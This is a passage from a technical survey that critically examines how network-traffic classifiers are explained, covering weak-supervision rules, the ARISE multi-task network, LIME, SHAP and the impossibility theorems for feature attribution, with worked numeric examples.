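This is an inference, since Lavinia does not report how many flows each LSTM classified as benign, but other results support it. Some LSTMs that learned from a single rule also scored 0.667. In the first two rows of the table, the combined rules and the LSTM gave the same output on every flow in the comparison, as two models with the same constant output would. Training on rules that vote only "benign" would also explain it, because such rules provide no examples of attacks.

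The synthetic data show a similar pattern. Two LSTMs each learned from a single rule that could only label flows benign, and a table gives their F1 scores as 0.096 and 0.09. If 5% of the flows were benign, a model that called everything benign would score 0.095. The evidence is weaker here because the paper's text gives one of these scores as 0.849 instead.

In the pair with the port 123 rule, that rule does vote "attack", but most flows from port 123 probably also receive a "benign" vote from the other rule, because three quarters of all Worf flows have at most 380 bytes, far below its limit of 537,300. The label model apparently resolved these conflicts in favor of "benign". The tree has the port rule at the top and classifies every flow from port 123 as an attack, which would explain why the tree and the LSTM disagree so often.

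If the inference is right, the tree gives different reasons for different flows even though the LSTM gives the same answer for all of them. Suppose a flow from port 50000 carries 300 bytes. The tree calls it benign because it has few bytes, and the LSTM also calls it benign. The operator would think she had found the LSTM's reason, but the LSTM would have called the flow benign whatever its size.

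### Checks that need no correct labels

F1 compares each model's output with the correct labels, so it cannot establish whether two models agree. In the first row of the table, the tree and the LSTM differ by only 0.045 in F1, yet they give different answers on more than a quarter of the flows. Comparing their outputs directly measures how often they agree, and it requires only a sample of traffic, without correct labels.

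The quickest check is to count how often the classifier gives each answer. If it gives every flow the same answer, there are no differences between its decisions for a rule to explain.

If both answers occur, the operator should compare the tree with the classifier separately for flows the classifier calls attacks and flows it calls benign. Suppose the classifier calls 300 of 10,000 flows attacks. The tree agrees on 120 of these and on 9,680 of the other 9,700. The two then agree on 98% of all flows, but on only 40% of the flows that raised an alert, which are the ones the operator wants explained. A tree that always answered "benign" would agree with the classifier on 97% of flows, so the overall figure is high mostly because attacks are rare.

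Inconclusive flows should be counted separately. The classifier must choose a class, but the tree can leave a flow undecided, and treating "inconclusive" as "attack" or "benign" can change the result considerably. In the Worf pair that uses only byte counts, a classifier that always answered "benign" would disagree with the tree only on flows that the tree left undecided.

The disagreements are worth examining first, because on those flows the tree certainly does not describe what the classifier did. It helps to group them by the rule that determined the tree's answer. If most come from the port 123 rule, the training labels produced by the label model may have contradicted that rule, which the operator can check by recomputing the labels. If the tree was inconclusive on most of them, the classifier has generalized beyond the rules, and she needs another way to explain it, such as fitting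 a tree to the classifier's own outputs instead of drawing it from the rules.

Flows on which the two agree are weaker evidence, because different features can lead to the same answer, as port and packet size might in the synthetic data.

### Running the rules instead of a classifier

For the two port rules, the trained LSTM scored 0.897, no better than the combined rules at 0.899. An operator could therefore have used the rules directly and had an exact explanation for every alert. Any change to a rule would also take effect on the next flow, without retraining.

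On Worf, one LSTM did improve on its rule. The rule calls a flow benign if its source port is at least 47,103, and it abstains on about three quarters of the flows. Its F1 was 0.313. The LSTM trained on its labels reached 0.727 and was the only Worf classifier to score higher than always answering "benign". An LSTM can improve on a rule only by giving different answers, mostly on flows where the rule abstains, and the rule cannot explain those answers. When a classifier merely matches its rules, they describe its answers well but could usually replace it. The main exception is a rule that needs information too slow or expensive to obtain in live use.

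Rules that are run directly can still be wrong. In CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic, many malicious flows have a source port below 6000. *ENCODE* (2022) traces the three most common of these ports to the range that the experiment's virtual machines used. A port rule like FLAMENCO's would look accurate on these data but would actually be detecting the virtual machines. On a company network, it would also label every reply from a web server an attack, because those replies come from port 80 or 443. If the rule runs directly, the alert can show "source port 443 is at most 6600", and an operator would see the mistake immediately, whereas the same mistake would be much harder to find inside an LSTM.

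Some mistakes are harder to spot even in a plain rule. The LANDER project's *ddos_hackathon-20200511* (2020) contains flow records from the same exchange as Worf. Routers there sampled one packet in 100 or one in 4,096, depending on the interface, and the software that reads the records multiplies the counts back up. A flow with one sampled packet therefore appears to have 100 or 4,096 packets. Worf's limit of 100 packets is the 75th percentile of its packet counts. If some of its records went through the same process, the rule "benign if at most 100 packets" would partly separate flows by the interface that recorded them. The explanation would be exact, but the operator would misunderstand it unless she knew how the routers sampled packets.

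Larger systems in live use already combine simple detectors. *WIF* (Plný, Hynek and Šiška, 2024) describes the Weak Indication Framework, a software library for building detectors out of "weak indicators". An indicator can be an address blocklist, a text pattern or a machine-learning model. Developers choose how to combine the results, for example by majority vote or with Boolean rules.

One of their detectors looks for hidden tunnels, such as connections through Tor or a virtual private network (VPN). For each address, it collects indicators over 15 minutes, including contact with known Tor addresses, confidence scores for two VPN protocols and use of those protocols' default ports. It converts each indicator to true or false and applies Boolean rules. An alert contains the address, the rule that matched, and the intermediate results with their explanations. These are the steps that produced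 the alert, so there is no need for a separate model that approximates the detector.

The tunnel detector processed an average of about 674,000 flows per second on a single processor thread, fast enough for a large internet provider. Plný and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the four detectors they built, so their tests do not show whether a trained classifier would catch more.

Their other detectors are less transparent. The cryptocurrency mining detector combines text patterns with a machine-learning model, and the detector for malware on connected devices uses a machine-learning model to recognize traffic to an attacker's control server. When one of these models contributes to an alert, the operator can learn which component triggered it, but not which features of the flow produced the model's output.

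## Explaining a classifier one sub-task at a time

The components of a WIF detector are separate programs, so an alert can list what each one found. In 2022, Knofczynski and colleagues published ARISE, which builds a similar division into a single neural network. The network has separate outputs for noise, congestion, packet loss and sudden changes in latency, and the operator can read each one. The researchers go further and claim that ARISE "excels in enhancing the local interpretability" of such models, where "local" refers to sub-tasks.

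### Four rules and one shared network

The labeling functions in ARISE work on round-trip times, and two of them depend on percentiles of the dataset. Suppose that on some path 30% of readings are below 40 ms (the 30th percentile) and 75% are below 50 ms (the 75th percentile). The rules are then:

- noise: the reading is at least 1.5 times the 75th percentile, here 75 ms
- congestion: the reading is at least 1.2 times the 30th percentile but below the noise threshold, here from 48 ms up to 75 ms
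- loss: the reading is 0, because the datasets record a packet that never arrived as 0
- changepoint: the reading differs from the average of its neighbors by more than a threshold, which is 30 ms for one of the two data collections

Knofczynski and colleagues chose the noise and congestion thresholds after examining several of the datasets. Each rule returns either 1 or 0 and never abstains. Since each sub-task has only one rule, there are no conflicting votes for a label model to combine, and the rule's output is used as the training label. An operator only has to run four short rules to trace a label.

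However, the rules do not match the paper's description of noise as a brief spike and congestion as a rise that lasts, because neither rule takes duration into account. On the path above, an hour of readings at 80 ms would all count as noise, while a single reading of 60 ms among readings of 45 ms would count as congestion. In *Applications of Machine Learning for Networking Research*, a thesis on the same system, Knofczynski (2022) openly declines to define either term rigorously. The mismatch matters because a sub-task explanation consists mostly of the name of the output. An operator may take "congestion" to mean a queue of waiting packets, but ARISE uses it to mean that the reading was moderately high.

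Each reading passes through two hidden layers that all the sub-tasks share, and then through a separate layer for each sub-task, called a task head. The code for this part comes from the multi-task work of Ratner and colleagues. Noise and congestion both appear as unusual latency, so what the shared layers learn for one may help with the other. Each head makes its prediction independently, so the network can label one reading as both noise and congestion.

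Sharing also reduces training time. Separate models for N sub-tasks need 2N hidden layers, whereas ARISE needs 2 + N layers in total. An operator can add a sub-task by training only a new head. On the smaller dataset, training three sub-tasks together took 15 seconds on average, while training three separate models one after another took 375 seconds.

### What the F1 scores measure

The smaller collection appears to be the data from the EMERGE test. It comes from Ark, a measurement project of the research group CAIDA, and consists of traceroute readings from a machine in Georgia on one day in 2019. The larger collection contains 2.5 million pings, split into 100 sets of 25,000, from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement probes.

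No person checked the labels in either collection. Knofczynski and colleagues treated the output of the labeling functions as correct, assuming that operators can write rules that describe the events accurately. An F1 of 1 therefore means that the network reproduces the rules perfectly. Three standard statistical methods scored poorly in the same comparison, which shows that they disagree with the rules but not that they are worse at finding congestion.

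On the Ark data, separate models matched the rules well for loss (0.997), noise (0.995) and congestion (0.907), and ARISE improved on them by 2.23 percentage points on average. The gain was much larger for changepoints, where the separate model scored 0.554 and ARISE scored 0.989. On the Atlas data, the separate model scored 0.506 for changepoints and ARISE scored 0.695.

Knofczynski and colleagues attribute such gains to sharing information between sub-tasks. Extra depth does not seem to be the reason, since a separate changepoint model with ten hidden layers still scored only 0.560. But the separate models were also trained differently, with synthetic examples and several techniques against overfitting that ARISE did not use. One could isolate the effect of sharing by training ARISE's network with a single head and comparing the results.

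Because the labels are the rules' outputs, the scores also measure how well each rule describes its head. An operator who reads the changepoint rule can predict the head's output almost perfectly on Ark, but not on Atlas, where the F1 is 0.695. If the head misses as many changepoints on Atlas as it wrongly reports, about three in ten of its changepoint alarms contradict the rule. Those alarms most need an explanation, and neither the rule nor the head's name explains them.

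Another problem with the Atlas sets is that each one mixes readings from many sources and destinations, so the same percentiles apply to short and long paths. Suppose that 80% of the readings come from paths that take about 30 ms and 20% from a path that takes 150 ms. The 75th percentile is then about 30 ms and the noise threshold about 45 ms. Every reading from the long path therefore counts as noise, and a network that learned this perfectly would be detecting distance rather than noise.

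### Three stages and a shrinking overlap

The claim about interpretability rests on three stages at which operators contribute their knowledge:

1. Labeling: the operator writes the rules and applies them to the data.
2. Composition: she identifies what the sub-tasks have in common and designs the shared layers accordingly.
3. Production: she examines the trained network's outputs on sample data, looks for relationships between the sub-tasks, and uses what she finds to revise the rules or the network.

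Knofczynski and colleagues illustrate the stages with one subset of the Ark data. The approximate shares of readings are:

| Stage | Noise only | Noise and congestion | Congestion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labeling | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| 2. Composition | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| 3. Production | 19% | 1% | 35% |

The shares add up to 55% at every stage, and the other 45% of readings are normal. The paper treats the overlap as uncertainty and counts its fall from 25% to 1% as the improvement. It concludes that operators can accurately interpret the reasoning behind ARISE "in nearly every classification decision".

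The same paper states limits that fit poorly with this conclusion. It describes its discussion as "intentionally qualitative and minimally quantitative" and restricts it to sub-tasks. It also says that the interpretation depends on the operator's domain knowledge, which not every user has.

A smaller overlap means that the network gives more decisive answers, but these can be just as unexplained as ambiguous ones. If a reading moves from "noise and congestion" to "congestion only", the operator learns that the noise head no longer gives a positive output, but not what in the data made the difference. A program that chose between the two labels at random for every ambiguous reading would reduce the overlap to zero without explaining anything.

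It isn't clear that the overlap should shrink. Elsewhere in the paper, Knofczynski and colleagues argue for a multi-task network because one reading can show both noise and congestion, and a classifier that must choose a single class cannot report both.

The starting figure of 25% is also hard to explain. Under the printed rules, noise begins exactly where congestion ends. On the example path, a reading of 74.9 ms is congestion and one of 75 ms is noise, so the rules alone produce no overlap. The paper describes the 25% as readings in an area of uncertainty near the thresholds, but does not define how wide that area is.

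The share of noise is also hard to explain. At the first stage, 35% of the readings fall under noise, either alone or with congestion, but at most 25% of readings can exceed the 75th percentile of their own dataset, let alone 1.5 times that value. Perhaps the subset was slower than the dataset that supplied the percentile, or the illustration used different rules. The printed congestion rule could not have run as written because it uses a Python function that accepts only whole numbers, so the real code must have differed in at least that detail.

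If the printed rules are right, ordinary training could explain the final 1% at stage three, with no contribution from the operator after she wrote the rules. A network that had learned the rules perfectly would produce no overlap, and the scores on Ark show that the heads follow their rules closely.

At the third stage, the operator is also supposed to infer causes from relationships between the outputs, which can mislead her. Suppose a packet is lost on the example path while its neighbors take 47 ms. The dataset records the loss as 0 ms, which differs from the neighbors' average by 47 ms. That is over the 30 ms limit, so the reading is a changepoint as well as a loss. The two outputs coincide because the dataset records a missing value as zero, but an operator who repeatedly sees them together might conclude that packet loss accompanies real shifts in the network's behavior.

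Knofczynski and colleagues suggest that the shared layers learn to recognize volatility, meaning sudden rises in latency, and that both the noise and congestion heads use it. Their closest evidence is that adding the changepoint head raised the other scores by 0.7% on average, which is consistent with sharing but does not show what the heads share. They report no feature attributions, no test of an explanation against the network's internal workings and no study with operators.

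*FACE* (2025) offers two ways to test such a claim. It calls an explanation faithful if the concepts highlighted are those the model uses for its predictions. Concept deletion removes the most important concepts from the model's internal representation, one after another, and records how far accuracy falls. Concept insertion adds the concepts to a blank representation and records how quickly accuracy recovers. For ARISE, a researcher could remove whatever encodes volatility from the shared layers. If the noise and congestion heads kept their accuracy, the suggested account of how they work would be wrong.

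### When the whole task does not match its parts

ARISE can also combine sub-tasks into a larger task with its own head. Task 1 is supposed to remove noisy readings and then find changepoints that lead to congestion. Task 2 does the same for packet loss. The paper's introduction instead describes Task 1's changepoints as occurring after congestion.

The training label for Task 1, however, is a logical OR. It is positive if the noise rule, the changepoint rule or the congestion rule is positive. Take a reading of 76 ms on the example path, with neighbors that all take 47 ms:

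- noise: 76 is at least 75, so the rule returns 1
- congestion: 76 is not below 75, so the rule returns 0
- changepoint: 76 differs from 47 by 29, which is within the limit of 30, so the rule returns 0
- Task 1: 1 OR 0 OR 0 = 1

The neighbors are also normal, since congestion begins at 48 ms. So there is no congestion or changepoint here, and Task 1 is positive only because of the noise it was meant to remove.

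Replacing OR with AND would not fix the label. No reading can be both noise and congestion under the printed rules, so the answer would always be negative. The description requires a changepoint that is not noise, followed by congestion. No combination of the three answers for a single reading can express that order, but a rule might check whether most of the next 20 readings are congested.

The OR also makes Task 1 positive often. In the subset that illustrates the three stages, about 55% of readings are noise or congestion, so at least that many would be positive for Task 1. A model that always predicted positive would have an F1 of about 0.71.

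ARISE scored 0.989 on Task 1 and 1.0 on Task 2 with the Ark data, and 0.886 and 0.779 with the Atlas data. These scores measure agreement with the OR, not whether the network can find changepoints that lead to congestion or loss.

The comparison scores for separate models, 0.554 on Ark and 0.506 on Atlas, are estimates rather than measurements of the combined tasks. Knofczynski and colleagues assumed that a chain of separate models would do only as well as its worst member, the changepoint model. That assumption doesn't suit an OR, because the combined answer is still correct if the noise model catches a reading that the changepoint model misses. In ARISE's own results, for example, the Task 1 score on Atlas was 0.886, although the changepoint head scored only 0.695.

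Even if the label is correct, the sub-task outputs might not be the reasons for the Task 1 output. The paper states in one place that combined tasks use the outputs of the other heads, and in another that the heads operate independently. If the Task 1 head reads the shared layers directly, it can be positive when the noise, changepoint and congestion heads are all negative, and no sub-task output would explain the result to the operator.

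A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by design. It first predicts a set of concepts that people can understand, then uses only those concepts to make the final classification (*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). An operator could get the same effect in ARISE by replacing the Task 1 head with a written rule that computes its answer from the other three outputs. The rule would explain the last step exactly, but it would not explain how the network arrived at "noise".

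If she keeps the Task 1 head, she can count the readings where its output differs from the OR of the other three outputs, since the sub-task outputs don't explain those cases.

### What an operator gains from separate outputs

The 76 ms reading also illustrates the best argument for sub-task outputs. An operator who received only the Task 1 alarm might spend an hour looking for congestion. If she could also see that the noise head was positive and the other two were negative, she would find the mistake in the task's definition almost at once, without needing to know how the noise head works.

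Separate outputs could also help operators respond to attacks. Popovski (2022), the editor of the journal that published ARISE, praised the paper as an important step towards explainable models and interviewed Knofczynski and colleagues, who proposed detecting amplification attacks with one sub-task for each protocol that attackers exploit. The sub-tasks would share features such as packet counts and the number of distinct source addresses. If the head for NTP, the protocol used by time servers, gave a positive output for the alert about port 123, the operator would know which traffic to filter first. She still would not know whether the sender was an attacker or the badly configured monitoring tool.

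In the same interview, they said ARISE is ill-suited to problems with only one task, such as removing noise. They also acknowledged that a good multi-task model typically requires more domain knowledge than a black box. They see this as an opportunity to overcome operators' distrust, but it also adds work, because someone has to choose the sub-tasks, write a rule for each and decide what the heads should share.

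### Work since ARISE

ARISE's claim about interpretability seems to have had no direct follow-up. The publication list of the University of Oregon's *CAREER* project, which helped to fund the system, runs to July 2025 and includes no later paper on it. *Bootstrapping Trust in ML4Nets Solutions with Hybrid Explainability*, a 2024 workshop paper by Elfandi, Sagalyn and colleagues that shares two authors with ARISE, instead combines local and global explanations. Multi-task learning for networks has continued for other reasons. MUTA (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) runs several prediction tasks together inside network switches to save resources.

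Concept-based explanation is probably the closest successor to the idea of explaining a network model through named components. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains trained models in terms of networking concepts and, unlike the ARISE paper, reports the fidelity of the explanations. Fidelity was between 93% and 99% in tests on video streaming, congestion control and DDoS detection.

In their 2026 conference paper *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst object that this approach needs a list of concepts fixed in advance. The approach assumes that the list covers all of the model's reasoning and provides no way to check, so an explanation can look plausible and still omit part of that reasoning.

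The same objection applies to ARISE, whose heads can report only events that someone named in advance. Suppose traffic on the example path moves to a longer route late in the day, and the readings rise from 47 ms to a steady 60 ms. No queue has formed, but every reading now falls between 48 and 75 ms. A network that has learned the rules will report congestion for the rest of the day, because it has no head for a change of route.

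## Attributing one decision to features of the traffic

A feature attribution divides one output of the classifier among the features of the flow, without relying on a list of named events. Each feature's number shows how far that feature pushed the output towards or away from "attack".

Take the flow from source port 5555 again, with packets averaging 80 bytes. Suppose that the trained classifier outputs 0.857 for it, the same probability that the label model computed from the two votes, and that it uses only two features:

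| | Small packets | Large packets |
|---|---|---|
| Low port | 0.857 | 0.90 |
| High port | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An operator with this table needs no explanation method, because the table already shows everything the classifier does. Real flow records can have 80 features or more, so no such table is possible for them. The small example makes it easy to check what the two most common methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate.

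### LIME: a linear model around one flow

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a surrogate model near one data point. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with examples from text and images. Applied to a flow, it works like this:

1. Give each feature a switch. "On" keeps the flow's own value, and "off" replaces it with another value.
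2. Turn off random switches to create many altered flows, and run the classifier on each one.
3. Weight each altered flow by its closeness to the original.
4. Select at most K features and fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs.

The linear model g is the one that minimizes this sum over the altered flows:

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]², where π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the altered flow z, and z′ is that flow's list of switches. D(x, z) is the distance between the original flow x and the altered flow z, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

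In the example, let "off" mean a high port or large packets. There are four versions of the flow. Suppose that the original has weight 1, each version with one change has weight 0.5, and the version with both changes has weight 0.25. The best linear model is then:

g = 0.475 + 0.438 × port − 0.062 × size

The low port raised the output by about 0.44, and the small packets lowered it by about 0.06. For the flow itself, the linear model gives 0.851 rather than the classifier's 0.857 because a linear model cannot represent how the two features interact.

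The choice of weights affects the result. The port's number is 0.43 when all four versions have equal weight, and 0.46 when the version with both changes has almost none. The difference is too small to matter here, but it can be large when a classifier's output changes sharply between neighboring flows. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation in such a case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered flows and showing the operator that measurement as well.

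The number of altered flows also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in a timing test and considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise. *EXPLAIN-IT* (2020) used 100 for each YouTube session it explained. It then listed the top ten features, with conditions such as downlink packets longer than 1,380 bytes. For a record with 80 features, 100 samples would barely exceed the number of weights a full linear model has to fit.

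A short list is easier to read, but it can omit opposing evidence. With K set to 1, the operator would see the port but not learn that the small packets counted against an attack.

### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies the Shapley value, used earlier to credit labeling functions, to the features of one input, here a network flow. It starts from the classifier's average output over a reference set. It then reveals the flow's feature values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each value causes.

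Suppose the reference set contains only flows with high ports and large packets, for which the classifier outputs 0.50. Two features can appear in two orders:

- port first: the output rises from 0.50 to 0.90, then the size lowers it to 0.857
- size first: the output falls from 0.50 to 0.40, then the port raises it to 0.857

The port therefore gets (0.40 + 0.457) / 2 = +0.43, and the size gets (−0.10 − 0.043) / 2 = −0.07. Before rounding, they add up to 0.357, the difference between 0.857 and 0.50.

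For M features, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features without feature i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the flow's values and the others come from the reference set. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

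Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only this formula satisfies three conditions together. The numbers must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof doesn't specify how to compute v, so two analysts can use the same formula and get different numbers.

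An exact calculation needs an average output for every set of features. Two features have four sets and 80 have about 10²⁴, so Pekár and colleagues point to approximations such as Tree SHAP, for models built from decision trees, and Kernel SHAP, which works with any model. Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME in which Lundberg and Lee replaced the hand-picked weights with ones that lead to the Shapley values. The weights are infinite for the original flow and for the version with every switch off, so the features' contributions always sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two versions.

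### One decision, two reference sets

Now suppose all the reference flows still have large packets, but 95% of them come from low ports. The average output is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88. If we reveal the port first, the average rises to 0.90. If we reveal the size first, it falls to 0.834, then rises to 0.857 when we reveal the port.

| | High ports only | 95% low ports |
|---|---|---|
| Average output for the reference set | 0.50 | 0.88 |
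| Port | +0.43 | +0.02 |
| Size | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Output for the flow | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Both columns explain the same decision by the same model. The port appears to be almost the whole reason for the alert with the first reference set, but it hardly matters with the second, because nearly every flow in that set has a low port too. Both calculations are correct, but the second explains why the flow scored slightly below the average for its reference set, which is probably not what an operator with an alert wants to know.

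An engineer can create such a set by accident by sampling it from laboratory data that consist mostly of attacks. The average output will then already be high, so features the attacks have in common will receive little credit. Recent traffic that the classifier labeled benign is usually a better comparison for an alert, because the attribution then shows what distinguished this flow from traffic that raised no alarm.

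The port matters to this decision even though its attribution is small. If the flow had come from a high port, the output would have been 0.40, and a classifier that raises alerts above 0.5 would not have raised one. If every flow in the reference set had a low port, the port's attribution would be exactly zero, but changing the port to a high one would still cancel the alert.

### Flow statistics, packets or bytes

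Attributing a decision also requires choosing which parts of the input receive scores. For a flow record, the obvious choice is its statistics, such as packet count and duration. For a latency series, each round-trip time can receive a score. For raw packets, each byte often receives a score, which an operator can interpret only if she knows which protocol field the byte belongs to.

Grouping features makes the calculation easier and the result more readable. *Explaining Class-of-Service Oriented Network Traffic Classification with Superfeatures* (Chowdhury, Liang and Tizghadam, 2019) sorts 266 flow features into five groups: packet, protocol, rate, burst and timing information. Five groups have only 32 subsets, so the researchers could calculate the sum in SHAP's formula exactly. Their neural network predicted whether a flow was sensitive to delay and was 92.5% accurate on a test set drawn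 from 43,590 encrypted flows. Protocol information moved the prediction furthest towards "delay sensitive" for one chat flow, and timing information did so for one internet call.

They tested whether similar flows received similar explanations. For each test flow and each of the five feature groups, they found the most similar of 2,000 already explained flows and used its Shapley value for that group. The sum of the five values had a correlation of 0.83 with the network's real output. Deep SHAP, an approximation for neural networks, reached 0.66 when each of the 266 features was its own group. The grouped explanations were therefore more consistent, but they did not test whether the network relied on the features credited in the explanations. Grouping also hides detail. "Protocol information" covers 51 features, including both ports, and an operator who has to correct a port rule needs to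 know which one mattered.

### Flows that no network could send

Both methods run the classifier on mixtures of real flows, and many of these mixtures are impossible. Suppose the flow in the alert has 1,000 packets and 80,000 bytes, and a reference flow has 10 packets and 10,000 bytes. When SHAP keeps the packet count but takes the byte count from the reference flow, it creates a flow of 1,000 packets averaging 10 bytes each, although an IPv4 header alone takes at least 20 bytes. The training data contained nothing like this flow, so the classifier's output for it is arbitrary, but SHAP still uses that output in the explanation.

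The problem is common because flow features are correlated. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (2026) found strong positive correlations between packet counts and total lengths in CICIDS2017, a widely used intrusion dataset. It marked one feature for removal from any pair with a correlation above 0.95. This prevents the worst mixtures, but the remaining feature is then credited for both, and pairs just below the limit can still produce odd flows.

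Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP avoids impossible combinations of feature values in principle. It fills in the unknown features from flows that match the known ones, so a flow with 1,000 packets would get a plausible number of bytes. But finding enough matching flows is difficult, and the usual shortcut is to assume the features are independent.

Using matching flows can credit features that the classifier ignores. Suppose that a classifier uses only the packet count, and outputs 0.9 for many packets and 0.1 for few. Half the reference flows have many packets and many bytes, and the other half have few of both. For a flow with many packets, the independence shortcut gives the packet count +0.4 and the bytes 0, which correctly describes what the classifier computes. With matching flows, knowing the bytes reveals the packet count, so each feature gets +0.2, even though the classifier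 doesn't use the bytes. An operator therefore has to choose between testing the classifier on impossible flows and crediting features it may not use.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit, that a separate number for each feature cannot properly describe even very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also has a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which supports treating packets and bytes as one unit. Groups like those of Chowdhury and colleagues only partly achieve this, because they separate packet length from data rate, even though the two are correlated.

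Replacing bytes can be just as disruptive. *When Deep Learning May Not Be The Right Tool For Traffic Classification* (Ismailaj, Camelo and Latré, 2021) studied a network that read packets padded with zeros to a fixed length. Training it on payloads padded with random bytes instead cut its performance on file-sharing traffic by up to 90%. The network had apparently been inferring packet length from where the zeros began. An explanation method that "removes" the last bytes by setting them to zero also makes the packet look shorter to such a classifier, so it may attribute the effect of length to those bytes.

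### What the impossibility theorems prove

Operators usually want to use an attribution to predict what would happen if the flow were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods cannot support this use in general. The theorems cover every method with two properties:

- completeness: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output for the reference set
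- linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the real one.

If a classifier uses only the port, completeness requires the port's attribution to equal the classifier's output for the flow minus its average output over the reference set. Suppose that two such classifiers both output 0.857 at port 5555 and average 0.50 over the reference set. One classifier's output rises as the port number increases from 5500 to 5600, and the other's falls. The port's attribution is +0.357 for both, so the operator cannot tell from the attribution which classifier is in use.

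The main theorem extends this to many features. It imagines a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two kinds of local behavior, such as rising and falling:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the user's lowest probability of recognizing a classifier of one kind, and specificity is her lowest probability of recognizing one of the other kind. If she recognizes every falling classifier with a probability of at least 0.8, she recognizes some rising classifiers with a probability of at most 0.2. She could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and tossing a weighted coin. The proof constructs two models, one falling and one rising near the flow, then adjusts them far from the flow until their attributions are equal.

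The theorem's main assumptions are that some of the reference data lie outside the neighborhood the user asks about, which is nearly always true, and that the family of models is flexible enough to combine any local behavior with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with the common ReLU activation are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and attributions do work for them. The proof also assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. That would include port numbers but not yes-or-no features.

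The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that the attribution for a particular alert is misleading. Real training might rarely produce such worst-case models. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. The first is an average-case result for a very simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under the stated conditions, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and half of these models.

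Experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, with ten neural networks trained on each, tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

As an alternative, they made 20 copies of an input, changed one feature by a different amount in each, and recorded the classifier's outputs. An operator could do the same with ports from 4000 to 8000. If the classifier has learned the rule with a limit of 6600, the output will fall from 0.857 to 0.40 near that port, and she will see how changing the port would affect this alert. She can change the port alone, but if she changes the packet count, she should also adjust the bytes and the average size so that the record remains possible.

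SHAP's numbers can still correctly divide the difference between the model's output and a reference average among the features. But the theorems show that this division generally cannot be used to predict how the output would change if a feature had a different value.

### Attributions in network studies

Most studies of attribution for network classifiers used labels other than weak ones, but they still provide evidence on whether the methods identify the parts of the traffic that a classifier uses.

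*Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang, 2025) presents Traffic-Explainer, a method for models that read sequences of bytes or round-trip times. Traffic-Explainer multiplies the internal representation of each unit in the sequence by a mask value between 0 and 1. It tunes these values so that the classifier keeps its original answer, with a penalty if the mask lets through more than a set limit. The units with the highest mask values form the explanation.

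The researchers tested it on a transformer that recognizes types of application. One test kept only the chosen bytes and counted how often the classification stayed the same. The other removed them and counted how often it changed. With a budget of 5%, the results for two of the four datasets were:

| Method | VPN: same when kept | VPN: changed when removed | Non-Tor: same when kept | Non-Tor: changed when removed |
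|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-Explainer | 97.5% | 82.8% | 96.1% | 71.1% |
| LIME | 94.9% | 69.4% | 69.0% | 21.0% |
| Gradient of the output | 69.4% | 50.3% | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| Random choice | 35.7% | 4.5% | 42.4% | 1.8% |
| SHAP | 33.8% | 0% | 44.2% | 0% |

An appendix to the paper defines the removal score the other way round, as the share of classifications that stay the same. That can't be right, because removing random bytes would then change more than 95% of the classifications.

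Traffic-Explainer clearly found bytes that influence the classifier. Its lead in the first test is less impressive because the method tunes its mask for almost exactly what that test measures. The removal test is more independent, and Traffic-Explainer has a large lead there. The SHAP results look faulty because they are identical for budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%, and removing the bytes that SHAP ranked highest never changed a classification in any of the four datasets. They are therefore weak evidence against SHAP itself.

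The meaning of "5% of bytes" is also unclear. The method's description has one mask value for each position in the sequence, but the experiments use 257 mask values, which matches the 256 possible byte values plus a padding marker. If each mask value applies to a byte value, choosing zero keeps every zero byte in the flow, so 5% of the values could cover much more than 5% of the traffic.

In another experiment, Ponraj and colleagues swapped the 10% most important bytes between flows from different countries. The classifiers, including two that had not supplied the explanation, often switched to predicting the other country. This shows that several classifiers depend on these bytes. Ponraj and colleagues also conclude that the bytes truly characterize each country's traffic, but models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut, so the bytes might not identify a country in other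 data.

Di Monda, Nascita and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Impact of Encryption on Traffic Classification through Explainable AI*, a 2025 conference paper, studied a classifier that recognizes mobile apps from only 25 labeled flows each. It reads the first 512 payload bytes along with the size, direction and timing of the first ten packets. They used Integrated Gradients, which assigns byte m this number:

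φ(m) = (x(m) − x′(m)) × ∫₀¹ ∂p( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂x(m) dα

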